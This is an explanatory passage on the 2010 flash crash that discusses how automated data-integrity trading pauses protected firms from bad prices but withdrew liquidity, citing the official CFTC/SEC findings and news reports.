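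Halts can also harm everyone else, as they did on 6 May 2010, when the prices of many American shares collapsed and mostly recovered within minutes. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official CFTC and SEC report that became the standard account of this "flash crash", traced its start to a large sale of stock-index futures in an already nervous market.

According to extracts in Benzinga's *SEC Report Lessons Learned from the Flash Crash*, many firms had programmed their own trading pauses, triggered by different combinations of market signals. When prices fell sharply in the Flash Crash, some systems shut down automatically and left traders to decide what to do next. Traders asked, among other things, whether the prices were real or the result of bad data. These data-integrity pauses protected firms from trading on false prices.

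The firms had good reason to be suspicious. According to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC Panel Issues Report on May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes for 1,665 securities were late by 5 to 20 seconds or more from 2:44 p.m. A firm that compared them with the exchange's faster private feeds would have found large mismatches, although nobody had tampered with either.

But the collapse was real, and the pauses removed genuine orders just when they were needed. Some sales then reached "stub quotes", placeholder orders at prices that market makers never expected anyone to accept. Shares traded for as little as a penny and as much as $100,000. More than 20,000 orders were filled at prices over 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The exchanges cancelled those trades after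 the market closed, but let many other badly priced ones stand.

The data-integrity pauses were only one reason firms withdrew. Firms also withdrew because they had reached their risk limits or feared that exchanges would cancel some of their trades but not others. The findings therefore don't show how much damage the pauses did by themselves.

A firm can reduce the cost of a false alarm by trading in smaller amounts or switching to a backup feed while it checks the data. It may still need to stop trading completely if it can't trust any of its sources. An attacker could also exploit the alarm, since a crude change to one feed might set it off and remove a competitor's orders from the market for several minutes.
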